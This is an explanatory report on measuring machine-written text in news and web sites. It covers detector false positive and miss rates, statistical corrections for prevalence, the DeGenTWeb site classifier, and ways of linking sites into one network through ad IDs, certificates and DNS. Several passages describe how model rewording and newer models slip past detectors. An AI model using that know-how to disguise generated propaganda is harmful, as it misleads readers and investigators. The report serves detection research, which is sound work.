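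| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

The detectors agreed on 882 of the 1,000 articles, or 88.2 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Because Pangram's labels were split evenly, two unrelated detectors would have agreed about half the time, so kappa is (0.882 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.764.

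Pangram alone called the text AI in 108 of its 118 disagreements with GPTZero, but much of that imbalance comes from the sample, half of which was articles Pangram had already called AI-generated. In the full set of newspaper articles, Pangram called only 5.2 per cent AI-generated and 90.9 per cent human. At the rates in the table, 1,000 ordinary newspaper articles would include about 11 that only Pangram calls AI and about 18 that only GPTZero does, though the 18 is rough because it depends on just ten articles. The comparison cannot show which detector was right, because nobody knows who wrote the articles.

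Texts from before ChatGPT avoid that problem. Pangram flagged five, or 0.10 per cent, of 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers published before December 2022. That rate is very low, though it is a hundred times the company's figure for news. Opinion pieces may be harder to classify, however, and "mixed" labels counted as flags.

The false negatives look worse. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) first tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written and 200 machine-written texts from curated collections, and neither made a mistake. They then tested 105 recent articles, 15 from each of seven sites that journalists and experts had documented as publishers of AI content. After the researchers sorted the "mixed" results into one group or the other, Pangram labelled 72 articles as AI and 33 as human. If a model wrote all 105, Pangram missed 33 (31.4 per cent) and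 GPTZero missed 32 (about 30 per cent).

Allaham and Diakopoulos call it reasonable to assume that every article in their sample was machine-written, but they could not verify this. A site known for AI content may also run press releases, copied journalism or the occasional article by a person, and "human" would then be the correct label. The two detectors disagreed on 19 articles, so both labelled the same 23 as human. If those 23 really were human and a model wrote the other 82, Pangram missed 10 of 82, or 12 per cent, which is the low end of a rough range. The true rate could still fall outside this range, because two detectors can be wrong about the same text.

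*DetectZoo* (2026) re-ran a large set of published detectors on the same material. Text that a model had generated from scratch was the easiest to recognise, and text that it had rewritten from an existing article was the hardest. Averaged over all methods, the score for ChatGPT's text was 0.64, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers trained on examples did best. CopyCop's articles are rewrites, as are many on commercial content farms, so error rates measured on freshly generated text probably understate how often detectors fail on these sites.

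These error rates make a flag much more informative than a clean result. If Pangram wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of human texts and misses 31.4 per cent of machine-written ones, it is 686 times as likely to flag a machine-written article as a human one (68.6 per cent against 0.1). If an article had an even chance of being machine-written before the test, a clean result still leaves a 24 per cent chance, or 11 per cent with the lower miss rate of 12 per cent. The 0.1 per cent comes from edited national newspapers and may be too low for other kinds of writing, but even at 1 per cent a flag would be strong evidence.

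Newer versions may miss fewer machine-written articles. Pangram says its latest version makes one mistake per 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). But its 2024 figures were also excellent, and they did not predict how the detector performed on the seven sites.

### Pink slime by its style

Pink slime has a recognisable style, which some researchers have tried to detect directly. In *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) sampled 40,000 articles published by known pink slime outlets between 2021 and 2023. Removing near-duplicates cut the sample by three quarters, but cut a comparable set from real local newspapers by only a tenth. The pink slime articles averaged 9 sentences and the newspaper articles 23.

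The best classifier told the two kinds apart with an F1 score of about 89. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged articles that were pink slime with the share of pink slime articles that were flagged. The researchers then had language models reword the pink slime articles and ran the same classifier again. The score fell to between 61 and 69 with open models, and to 48 and 50 with the two commercial models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Further training on reworded articles raised the score on them to about 75 but lowered it on the original articles by one to three points.

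This classifier learned to distinguish two groups of outlets, not machine writing from human writing, and much pink slime from those years came from templates that involved no language model. The drop from 89 to about 49 shows that the old style is no longer a reliable guide to who published an article. A detector such as Pangram looks for signs of machine writing instead, and might flag the reworded versions more easily than the originals.

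An article's structure may be a more durable clue than its wording. For *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) collected 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT and had five models write their own versions from the same briefs. A classifier that used only structural features, such as the order of the points and the kind of evidence, scored 97.0 on a version of F1, and 96.1 after the models had reworded their posts. The features were also used to identify the correct author out of six (a human or one of the five models), which succeeded for 68.6 per cent of posts, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. This is far better than the rewriting test did on CopyCop, but the problem was easier because the true author was always on the list. It is doubtful how well the method would work on political networks, because when a model rewrites a newspaper story, much of the structure may still be the reporter's.

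### Texts that detectors handle badly

Short texts give a detector little to measure. Binoculars improves steadily as a text gets longer. Pangram version 3.1 requires at least 75 words, and the company says its resolution is about the same length, so a short human passage inside machine text may not show up separately. The average CopyCop article in the French corpus has around 250 tokens, enough for only two or three passages of that length. Long texts can also cause errors. With version 3.3, Pangram acknowledged that the previous model sometimes labelled the later parts of machine-written documents over 2,000 words as human.

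Some articles mix human and machine writing, so a detector needs defined categories before its accuracy can be judged. According to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*, Pangram counts help with spelling, grammar and translation as light assistance, and rewriting larger sections or adding material as moderate assistance. A CopyCop article combines a newspaper reporter's facts, a model's wording and an operator's political instructions, and a label for the wording cannot show where the facts or instructions came from. Mixed texts can also arise innocently, as in a Calexico Chronicle article that Russell and colleagues found. Pangram labelled it as human, although it contained a machine-written quotation that the reporter had probably received in that form.

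Detection methods that rely on predictability can mistake famous passages for machine-written text. The US Constitution appears so often in training data that language models can predict its next word almost perfectly, and Binoculars gives it a score of 0.76, well on the machine side of the threshold. Hans and colleagues tested 11 famous texts, and three were classified as machine-written. Emi and Spero cite this weakness, using the Declaration of Independence as an example, as a reason to train a classifier instead. In political news, the problem should arise mainly when an article consists largely of a well-known speech or legal text.

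*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, a November 2026 critique by Olivier Las Vergnas, an emeritus professor at Université Paris Nanterre, examines AI detection in documents that combine several sources. Las Vergnas submitted a 2024 magazine article that openly featured a text by ChatGPT alongside exchanges, references and editorial material. Pangram 4.1 rated the whole PDF 93 per cent human, and some passages that the magazine had credited to ChatGPT fell in segments it labelled human with high confidence. In another trial, sentences moved to a different category when only the text around them changed.

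Las Vergnas's trials show that a label belongs to a segment in its context, so it is unsafe to pick one sentence from a report and conclude that a machine wrote it. Las Vergnas does not present the trials as a benchmark or derive an error rate from them. Pangram also warns in its documentation of problems with reference lists and text extracted from PDFs. Investigators checking a news site can avoid some of these problems by submitting only the body of an article, without menus, captions and reader comments.

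Las Vergnas also argues that a text cannot show how a person used a model to produce it, a limit that greater accuracy would not remove. If one researcher accepts a model's argument unread and another works out the same argument in a long critical exchange with the model, both could end up with identical wording, and nothing in the text would distinguish them. For a political site, this means that even a perfect detector could not reveal whether an editor had read the article, chosen its slant or checked its claims. Emi and Spero themselves warn against treating a detector as the only evidence in plagiarism cases, and they add that it cannot establish whether a news story is true.

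### Clues that need no detector

Some of the best evidence comes from ordinary checking. Every article that Russell and colleagues examined in a newspaper called Argonaut was labelled AI-generated, and they found no trace online of any of its staff. A reporter with no traceable career, no contact details and a profile picture found elsewhere online is a strong sign that a site is hiding something. It is weaker evidence that a machine wrote the text, because people helped to produce the stories published under Journatic's fake bylines.

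Factual errors can also help identify machine-written articles. Russell and colleagues checked by hand 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second, typically a made-up quotation, a wrong statistic or a misdated event. A single mistake is weak evidence, since human reporters make them too. A quotation that the supposed speaker never said is stronger evidence, and an investigator can often check it with one phone call.

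Leftover model replies, such as the comments on 115 of the French CopyCop articles, are the most direct clue. An article about chatbots may quote the same words, though, so someone still has to read the page.

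## How is the generated share of a site or network estimated?

The simplest estimate is the fraction of a site's articles that a detector flags, but it is nearly always wrong because false positives and false negatives seldom cancel out. On a site written almost entirely by a model, the detector has many generated articles to miss and few human ones to flag by mistake, so the estimate is too low. At an honest newspaper, where people write nearly everything, the few articles flagged may all be false positives.

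The generated share is the true fraction of a site's or network's articles that a language model wrote. Calculating it from the number of articles a detector flags takes a little algebra and good estimates of the detector's false positive and false negative rates, which are much harder to get.

### From flagged share to generated share

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how to derive it. Two quantities describe the test:

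- Sensitivity is the fraction of generated articles that the detector flags, or 1 minus the false negative rate.
- Specificity is the fraction of human-written articles that the detector passes, or 1 minus the false positive rate.

Let f be the flagged share and g the generated share. The flags consist of the generated articles that the detector catches and the human-written articles that it flags by mistake:

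f = sensitivity × g + (1 − specificity) × (1 − g)

Collecting the terms that contain g gives

f = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × g + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

g = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags that the detector would raise on a site with no generated articles. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for generated articles that the detector missed.

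Suppose Pangram flags 60 per cent of a site's articles. Its miss rate of 31.4 per cent on sites that journalists had reported for AI content gives a sensitivity of 0.686, and its false positive rate of 0.1 per cent gives a specificity of 0.999. The generated share is then (0.6 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.686 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.599 / 0.685, or about 87 per cent. If a detector with a specificity of 0.99 flags 1 per cent of another site's articles, the numerator is 0.01 + 0.99 − 1 = 0, so the result is consistent with the site having no generated articles, whatever the detector's sensitivity.

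The table applies the formula to four flagged shares. The 12 per cent miss rate is the low end of the rough range for Pangram on the same reported sites.

| Articles flagged | False positives 0.1%, misses 31.4% | False positives 0.1%, misses 12% | False positives 1%, misses 31.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| 60% | 87.4% | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| 80% | 117% (impossible) | 90.9% | 117% (impossible) |

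When a detector flags a lot of a site's content, as it does on AI content farms, its miss rate affects the estimate more than its false positive rate. The false positive rate matters more when the detector flags little. For a site with 60 per cent flagged, differences in the miss rate alone move the estimate from 68 to 87 per cent, and an honest report would give that range.

Impossible values can also reveal that the assumed error rates are wrong. A detector that catches 68.6 per cent of generated articles should flag hardly more than 68.6 per cent of a site written entirely by a model. If it flags 80 per cent, it must be catching a larger share of generated articles on that site, so the assumed miss rate is wrong. Edwards and colleagues describe such combinations of error rates as incompatible with the data. The formula gives a negative share when the detector flags fewer articles than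 its false positive rate predicts, which suggests that the assumed rate may be too high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction on a different classification task, reports zero in that case. That is sensible for a headline figure, but it hides this possible error.

### Finding error rates that fit the site

The correction depends on accurate error rates, and a rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. False positives are easier to measure than misses, since articles from before ChatGPT can serve as the test. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) tested detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of them and GPTZero 0.12 per cent, but Fast-DetectGPT, another detector based on how predictable a text is, flagged nearly 3 per cent. The study then classified an article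 as generated only if at least two of the three detectors flagged it, which reduces false positives but misses more generated articles.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied the full correction to computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. One of their methods finds the mixture of human and machine writing that best explains the adjectives in a whole group of papers, without labelling individual papers. On papers from 2020 to 2022, when the generated share should have been close to zero, it estimated 13.1 per cent for review papers and 1.9 per cent for other papers. They used these figures as false positive rates in the formula. Pangram produced no false positives on the old papers, so they did not adjust its counts.

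For review papers from 2025, the corrected estimate was 28.2 per cent and Pangram's count was 43.3 per cent. Both methods show a steep rise since 2023, so the trend is well supported, but the 15-point gap between them is large and remains after the correction for false positives.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that a detector's false positive rate can be much higher on web pages than on the texts used to set its threshold. They used a free model from Pangram, separate from its commercial detector, and set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a standard collection of human texts. The model flagged 4.5 per cent of English-language web pages from 2019 to 2021, and 28.5 per cent of pages that combined English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular domains, which suggests that page templates triggered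 the detector rather than the writing.

If the detector flags 4.5 per cent of a site, an investigator who trusts the 1 per cent false-positive rate and assumes a sensitivity of about 0.7 would conclude that a model wrote about 5 per cent of it. The true figure could easily be zero. Pangram's commercial version did far better on the same kind of material, flagging only 2 of 20,100 old pages. Any estimate therefore has to name the exact version of the detector.

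A political network created in 2024 has no articles from before ChatGPT on which to test a detector. The nearest substitute is older stories from similar sites, such as the automated ones on the Metric Media sites in 2019. A detector that flags those is reacting to templates, and its flags on a newer site with the same kind of stories would deserve little trust.

Miss rates are harder to measure. Researchers can generate test articles, but a site's operator may use a different model and instructions. Researchers can also test on sites known for AI content, as Allaham and Diakopoulos did to get the 31.4 per cent miss rate. If that rate is too high, any share corrected with it will also be too high.

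### What to do with "mixed" articles

The estimate of a detector's sensitivity depends on how articles labeled "mixed" are counted. Pangram labeled 58 of Allaham and Diakopoulos's 105 articles AI, 17 mixed and 30 human. Based on the detector's confidence, they moved 14 of the mixed articles to the AI group and 3 to the human group, which gave 72 flagged articles and a sensitivity of 0.686. Counting only the articles labeled AI would have given 0.552, and also counting every mixed article would have given 0.714.

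The flagged share has to be counted by the same rule that was used to measure the sensitivity. If a model wrote all of a site that resembles those seven, an investigator who counts only the "AI" label will find about 55 per cent flagged. Correcting this with the sensitivity of 0.686 gives an estimated generated share of 80 per cent, although the true share is 100 per cent.

Including mixed articles in the count also produces more false positives on human texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays and found very few false positives when only the label "AI" counted as AI use. Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when mixed labels also counted. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed labels and also accepted less confident results.

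Researchers do not agree on how to count articles that may mix human and AI writing. In the main part of their study, Allaham and Diakopoulos left out articles that Pangram labeled "Possibly AI" because the label could mean either that a person and an AI wrote the article together or that the detector was uncertain. Elazar and Antoniak counted the same label as generated. A mixed article can be a reporter's story with a paragraph from a chatbot in a newsroom, or a machine-written story with a pasted press release on a content farm. For a political site, the safest course is to publish the share both with and without the mixed articles.

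### Samples, full counts and articles that resemble each other

Researchers can estimate the generated share of a site by running a detector on every article or on a sample. The sample should be random, because the newest articles, or those that drew an investigator's attention, may differ from the rest. If the sample is 100 articles from a site with thousands, the flagged share can differ from the share for the whole site by several percentage points through chance alone.

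Edwards and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected share. In the notation used here, with s for sensitivity and c for specificity, the variance is

Var(g) = [ f(1 − f)/n + s(1 − s)g²/m + c(1 − c)(1 − g)²/r ] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of articles in the sample, m the number of generated texts used to estimate the sensitivity, and r the number of human texts used to estimate the specificity. If the detector flags 60 of 100 random articles, with m = 105 and r = 5,029, the corrected share is still 87 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 69 to 100 per cent. The value of r is the number of old opinion pieces used to estimate Pangram's false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

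A full count of a large site nearly eliminates the first term but doesn't change the other two. The interval would narrow only to between 76 and 99 per cent, because the sensitivity estimate still depends on those 105 articles. Uncertainty about a test's accuracy can be large. For example, in an East African HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues discuss, a rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 per cent. The correction lowered this to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

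The formula also assumes that articles are independent, but articles from one site share an operator, a prompt, a model and a page template. Suppose an investigator samples 15 articles from each of 20 sites in a large network, and each site is either completely generated or completely human. The 300 articles then give no more information about the network than one article from each site would. If half of them are generated, treating them as independent gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, but the correct margin is about 22.

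One remedy is to resample whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this with 82 scientific papers, each of which supplied many items to the analysis. The computer drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, randomly varied the two error rates, and calculated the corrected share. It did this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gave the interval. For a news network, the investigator would redraw sites instead of papers.

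The detector's mistakes cluster in the same way. If it cannot recognise the output of one prompt, it will probably miss most of the articles on a site that uses that prompt. An average miss rate of 31.4 per cent may combine sites where the detector catches every generated article with sites where it catches almost none. The correction is therefore more reliable for a large group of varied sites than for one site.

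A network's generated share can mean either the average share across its sites or the share of all its articles. For example, a network might have one site with 10,000 articles, a fifth of them generated, and nine sites with 100 articles each, all of them generated. The average site is then 92 per cent generated, but only 27 per cent of the network's articles are. Both figures are correct, and a critic of the network will be tempted to quote the larger.

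### DeGenTWeb: classifying a site instead of its articles

A different approach is to ask whether a site as a whole is mostly machine-written. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, developed a method for this with two other researchers. They start from the problem of rare targets. Suppose that 5 per cent of websites are mostly generated, and that a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 sites, it flags 50 correctly and 9 or 10 wrongly, so about one flag in six is a mistake. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for the fraction of flags that are right:

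sensitivity × g / (sensitivity × g + (1 − specificity) × (1 − g))

DeGenTWeb reduces such mistakes by combining the evidence from many pages, in four steps.

1. **Filtering the pages.** Software extracts the main text and leaves out menus and footers. The method keeps only English pages with at least 200 tokens of continuous prose, and drops any page that shares more than half its content with other pages on the same site.
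2. **Scoring 15 pages.** Binoculars scores 15 of the remaining pages, and a low score points to machine writing. A site with fewer than 15 suitable pages gets no label.
3. **Summarising the scores.** The method takes the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile of the 15 scores. These nine numbers describe the whole spread, so that one odd page cannot decide the result.
4. **Classifying the site.** A linear classifier multiplies each of the nine numbers by a weight, adds them up with a constant, and labels the site as generated or not according to which side of zero the total falls on.

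The classifier learns only ten numbers, nine weights and the constant, so it cannot memorise its training examples. The human-written examples were 10,000 sites that Common Crawl, a public web archive, saved in 2014. For the generated examples, the researchers took 1,172 of those sites and had language models write new text for every sampled page from a short description of the original page. They trained the classifier on half the sites and tested it on the rest, and repeated this 30 times with different halves.

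DeGenTWeb labelled 0.12 per cent of the human sites as generated and missed 1.5 per cent of the generated ones. It missed 2.2 and 2.6 per cent of the sites that the researchers had made with two commercial AI website builders, or roughly 2 per cent across the tests. These figures are cautious, since nine out of ten test runs matched or beat them. At a false positive rate of 0.12 per cent, only about one flag in 45 would be wrong in the example above. Most of the gain comes from filtering pages by length, prose and duplication, and from testing several pages per site. Without the filters, the method missed 13.7 per cent of generated sites, and with a single page per site it missed 15.2 per cent. One of the few human sites it mislabelled hosts the text of the Bible, a famous text of the kind that Binoculars misjudges.

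DeGenTWeb is meant to exclude sites where a person writes the text and a model improves it. To test this, He and Govindan built 328 more sites by having models rewrite the original pages, and treated these as not generated. DeGenTWeb labelled at most three of them as generated in any test run. CopyCop's rewrites of human journalism change the text more than polishing does, but the method might still classify many such political sites as human.

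He and Govindan then applied DeGenTWeb to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl's archives of 2020 to July 2026, and it labelled 7.3 per cent of them as mostly generated. Among sites whose earliest sampled page dates from the second half of 2022, the share was 2.0 per cent. It rose to 25.0 per cent for the first half of 2025, then dipped, and was 20.9 per cent for 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only 2,839 sites and covers only new sites with enough English prose to analyse. Two thirds of the sites that had any pages of such prose had fewer than the 15 needed.

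The dip probably reflects missed detections rather than operators going back to human writers. When the website builder Wix changed its AI tool in September 2026, the researchers made 67 new test sites with it, and DeGenTWeb missed every one. It also missed every test site they made with several 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, because Binoculars gave those pages scores typical of human writing. The reported percentages are therefore minimum figures. The standard correction cannot fix this, because if the detector catches almost none of the newest generated sites, the formula's denominator is close to zero and the flagged share carries no information about those sites.

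Replacing Binoculars with Pangram's commercial detector solved the problem in a small test, correctly classifying all 660 Wix articles and all 660 pages from 2014. The test cost about $100. The same analysis of 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 using Binoculars. Pangram is therefore too expensive for surveys of the whole web but practical for investigating one network. At the same rate, 15 pages from each of 50 sites would cost less than $60.

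### When the site changed hands or habits

A single percentage for a site's whole archive can mislead if the site changed over time. He and Govindan found 34,172 sites with at least four sampled pages from before ChatGPT's release and four from after. On 4,774 of these, or 14 per cent, the scores shifted clearly towards machine writing. Shuffling the dates at random produced the same pattern on only 334 sites on average, so chance explains few of the cases. One site on employee benefits kept its subject and its author's name throughout, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic.

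Operators who buy an established news site also get its human-written archive. A random sample of all the site's articles would understate the generated share of what it publishes now, perhaps by a lot. Estimating the share separately for each month or quarter avoids this and can also show when the share changed, which an investigator can compare with the date of a sale.

### What counts as a high share?

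*Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) was the first large measurement of machine-generated articles on news sites. Hanley and Durumeric trained their own detector and ran it on 15.46 million articles published by 3,074 sites between January 2022 and May 1, 2023. The average share of articles flagged as machine-generated rose from 0.39 to 2.22 per cent on the 1,059 sites that other researchers had classed as unreliable, and from 0.88 to 1.39 per cent on the 2,015 mainstream sites. In both groups, the increase was largest on the least visited sites.

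These percentages are small compared with the detector's errors. Hanley and Durumeric set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a test set of human articles. The starting level on both kinds of site was below that, so it is consistent with no generated articles. The 474 per cent rise on unreliable sites may therefore start from a base made up entirely of false positives, but a constant error rate would be hard to reconcile with the increase itself. The detector also caught only 64 per cent of articles that ChatGPT had rewritten from news stories. Correcting for both kinds of error puts the generated share on unreliable sites in May 2023 at roughly 2 to 3 per cent, depending on whether the false positive rate is 1 per cent or the 0.39 per cent flagged in January 2022.

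A high flagged share on one site does not necessarily mean that a chatbot is writing its news. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released, the detector flagged 42.5 per cent of the articles in the same data from opensecrets.org, a site about money in American politics. The study counted text from any automated software as machine-made, so the detector may have flagged standard reports built from data, or it may have misread the site's style.

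The best baseline for ordinary newspapers is the audit by Russell and colleagues, which covered about 186,000 articles published by some 1,500 papers between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent of the articles AI-generated and 3.9 per cent mixed, so it flagged about 9 per cent as partly or fully machine-written. The researchers did not correct this figure for detection errors. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a miss rate between 12 and 31.4 per cent, the formula gives 10 to 13 per cent.

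The flagged share varied widely around the average. Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 had 1.7 per cent of their articles flagged, against 9.3 per cent for smaller ones. In languages other than English the share was 31 per cent. Two chains of local papers, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had over 15 per cent flagged, and the Hearst papers less than 1 per cent. A supposed local paper with 60 per cent flagged is far outside the normal range for the industry. Yet Pangram also flagged 68 per cent of Boone's science and technology articles and 81 per cent of the weather reports at Advance Publications, which discloses its use of AI for them. A high share in a few subjects is therefore not a sign of a hidden political operator.

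The wider web has changed faster than newspapers. The October 2026 study by Visokay and colleagues covers 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. For each snapshot, the researchers divided domains into six groups by how central they are in the web's network of links, then included all of the roughly 900 most central domains and a random sample of the others. They picked pages at random within each domain and weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to how common it is.

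By one estimate, about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. It was 11.6 per cent on the most central domains and 27.5 per cent on the least central ones, which include most small businesses and local organisations.

Their statistical model extends the correction used above by estimating the true status of each page and the detectors' error rates together. It estimates the false positive rates mostly from pages that predate 2022, and the miss rates from collections of known machine text. Both rates can vary by language, and the false positive rate can also vary by domain type and page length. The interval for August 2026, from 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, is narrow for such a difficult measurement, and two weaknesses suggest that the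 real uncertainty is greater.

The model used by Visokay and colleagues ignores the resemblance between pages of the same domain, because including it would have taken too much computing. They acknowledge this but expect it to affect their estimates little. They also used Binoculars as a second detector on pages with English text, but in their fitted model its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was close to zero, so it hardly distinguished generated pages from human-written ones. The result therefore depends mostly on Pangram's free model. For pages without English, Pangram's model caught only 36 per cent of the known machine-generated text, which came from 2023 models.

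The 24 per cent is compatible with the 7.3 per cent from DeGenTWeb because the two figures measure different things. Visokay and colleagues count individual pages, including those that a model only edited, while DeGenTWeb counts sites that are mostly generated and deliberately excludes polished text. For a political news site in English, the closest comparison in Visokay and colleagues' data is the estimate for English-only pages, which was 32.8 per cent in August 2026. A site where a model wrote or edited 30 per cent of the pages would be about average for the English-language web, though it would have been well above the average American newspaper a year earlier.

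## How are separate sites shown to belong to one network?

Investigators link two sites to one operator by finding something they share that unrelated sites seldom have in common, such as an advertising account or an invented reporter. Even an exact figure for how much of a site's text is AI-generated cannot show who runs it, because many unconnected people use the same language models. The table ranks the usual links from strongest to weakest, based on how rarely unrelated sites share them.

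| Link between two sites | How often unrelated sites share it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Same private advertising account | Very rarely | An ad-management firm uses its own account on clients' sites |
| Same analytics account | Rarely | One web designer set up both sites |
| One security certificate for both domains | Rarely | A hosting company put several customers on it |
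| Same invented reporter | Rarely | Both sites buy articles from one supplier |
| Privacy policy naming the same company | Sometimes | One site copied the text, or the company only supplies software |
| Same server, with few other sites on it | Sometimes | Both use a small local host |
| Near-identical articles | Often | Both ran a press release or agency story |
| Same registration date | Often | Coincidence |
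| Same page design | Very often | Both chose a popular template |
| Same address at a large hosting company | Constantly | Both are ordinary customers |

Researchers have good measurements for the accounts at the top of the ranking and for a few large hosts at the bottom. The order in between is a judgement based on how each type of link usually arises.

### Advertising and analytics accounts

A website that shows Google ads carries a publisher ID in its code that identifies the account Google pays. According to *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022), each account has one holder, who cannot transfer it or merge it with another. Opening a separate account for every site is also hard work because Google forbids duplicate payees and checks bank details, in some countries also by mailing a PIN, according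 to *Hide and seek in Slovakia* (Mintal, Kalman and Fabián, 2021).

In April 2021 Papadogiannakis and colleagues visited the home pages of 962,000 popular websites. Up to 87.8 per cent of the publisher IDs they found appeared on a single site, and only 340 appeared on more than ten. But a publisher ID belonging to the blogging platform Blogger was on more than 364,000 websites, and firms that manage advertising for other people's sites, such as Ezoic, put their own IDs on them. An investigator who finds the same ID on two sites therefore has to search for it across the whole web before drawing any conclusion.

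Google Analytics, which counts a site's visitors, uses tracking IDs that can link sites to the same account. In older IDs, such as UA-123456-7, the first number identifies the account and the last identifies the property, so two sites with different endings can still report to the same account. Google has since retired that format. The newer IDs, which begin with G-, do not show the account, so an operator who creates a new one for each site leaves no visible match. Archived copies of older pages still contain the old IDs.

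Some matches come from typing errors or IDs left over from a previous owner. Anyone can also copy an ID from a page's public code, so a person could plant a rival's ID to create a false trail. Planting an advertising ID would send the ad income to the rival, which is one more reason to trust an advertising match over an analytics match.

Many sites have no such ID. Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Who Funds Misinformation?*, looked for Google IDs on sites that existing lists had labelled as fake or real news. They found none on 325 of 710 fake news sites (46 per cent), compared with 14 per cent of the real ones. Some of the fake news sites are funded by donations or online shops, and others do not seem to be run for income.

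Recorded Future found that the CopyCop sites count their visitors with Matomo, an open-source program that operators can run on their own servers. A Matomo ID is often a small number such as 1, so matching IDs don't show that two sites are connected. But the page code also contains the address of the server that collects the data, and two sites that send data to the same private server are very probably connected.

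### Servers, certificates and registration records

Every domain points to an IP address, the number of the machine that delivers its pages. Databases of past lookups, known as passive DNS, list the other domains that have pointed to the same address. If there are only thirty, all of them local news sites, the shared address is a good lead. A shared address is useless as evidence at a large hosting company. When Columbia Journalism Review's researchers looked up one site hosted by Squarespace and one by Wix, each address had more than five million domains. Services such as Cloudflare also relay traffic between readers and the real server, so a lookup returns only the service's own address.

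A security certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the right domain, and one certificate can cover several domains. Feisty Duck's *Certificate Transparency data is used to compromise WordPress before installation* explains that Google's Chrome browser has required publicly trusted certificates to appear in open logs since 2018. Anyone can therefore search for a domain and see which others shared its certificate, and when. These domains may all belong to one operator, or a hosting company may have grouped its customers together. Separate certificates do not show that sites are independent, because many operators now get a free, automatic certificate for each domain.

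Registering a domain creates a WHOIS record, which once often gave the owner's name and email address. Many records now show only the registrar or a privacy service, but they usually still include the registration date. People register many domains every day, so a shared date alone doesn't show that two sites are connected. Coincidence is much less likely when dozens of domains with similar local-news names are registered through one registrar on the same day, as with the 84 domains that the operator of CopyCop registered on 10 May 2024.

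Operators can avoid a cluster of registration dates by buying old domains. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes AutoBait, a commercial scheme that the advertising-measurement company DoubleVerify discovered. AutoBait's operators took advantage of existing domains' history and traffic. One of the sites was tied to a financial blogger who had died. An old domain's record gives the date its first owner registered it, and only archived pages or a change of server show when the site changed hands.

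Software can also use these records to spot suspicious sites before they publish anything false. *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (2020) trained a classifier on domain, certificate and hosting data to sort websites into disinformation, authentic news and everything else. In a preliminary live trial, the classifier found disinformation sites that nobody had reported. But two sites with the same label can have different operators, so the label alone doesn't show that they belong to one network.

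### How the Tow Center mapped 450 sites

The Tow Center's 2019 investigation of the Metric Media sites and their relatives is still the clearest example of the whole procedure. Priyanjana Bengani, who carried it out, described the steps in Columbia Journalism Review:

1. She started with one site from the Lansing State Journal's report and noticed that many of its stories came from Michigan Business Daily. Every other state had a similar "business daily".
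2. She looked up the Rhode Island one in RiskIQ, a security tool that finds sites with matching tracking IDs. Its ID for New Relic, a service that monitors website performance, was on 138 sites.
3. One of the 138 was Blockshopper, Brian Timpone's property-news site. WHOIS records showed that Timpone had also registered several of the others.
4. She entered all 138 domains into two passive DNS databases to find other domains on the same servers.
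5. She checked the new domains in RiskIQ for further shared IDs, then repeated the cycle.
6. She checked the results by hand to remove sites that did not belong, and used company registers and campaign finance records to identify the people involved.

The roughly 450 sites used about 25 IP addresses. Most Metric Media sites did not have the New Relic ID, so searching for the ID alone would have missed them. But the Maryland sites had it, and they also shared a server with the sites of Local Government Information Services (LGIS), an Illinois publisher that presented itself as a separate organisation. A few sites can connect two groups in this way, so they deserve the most careful checking.

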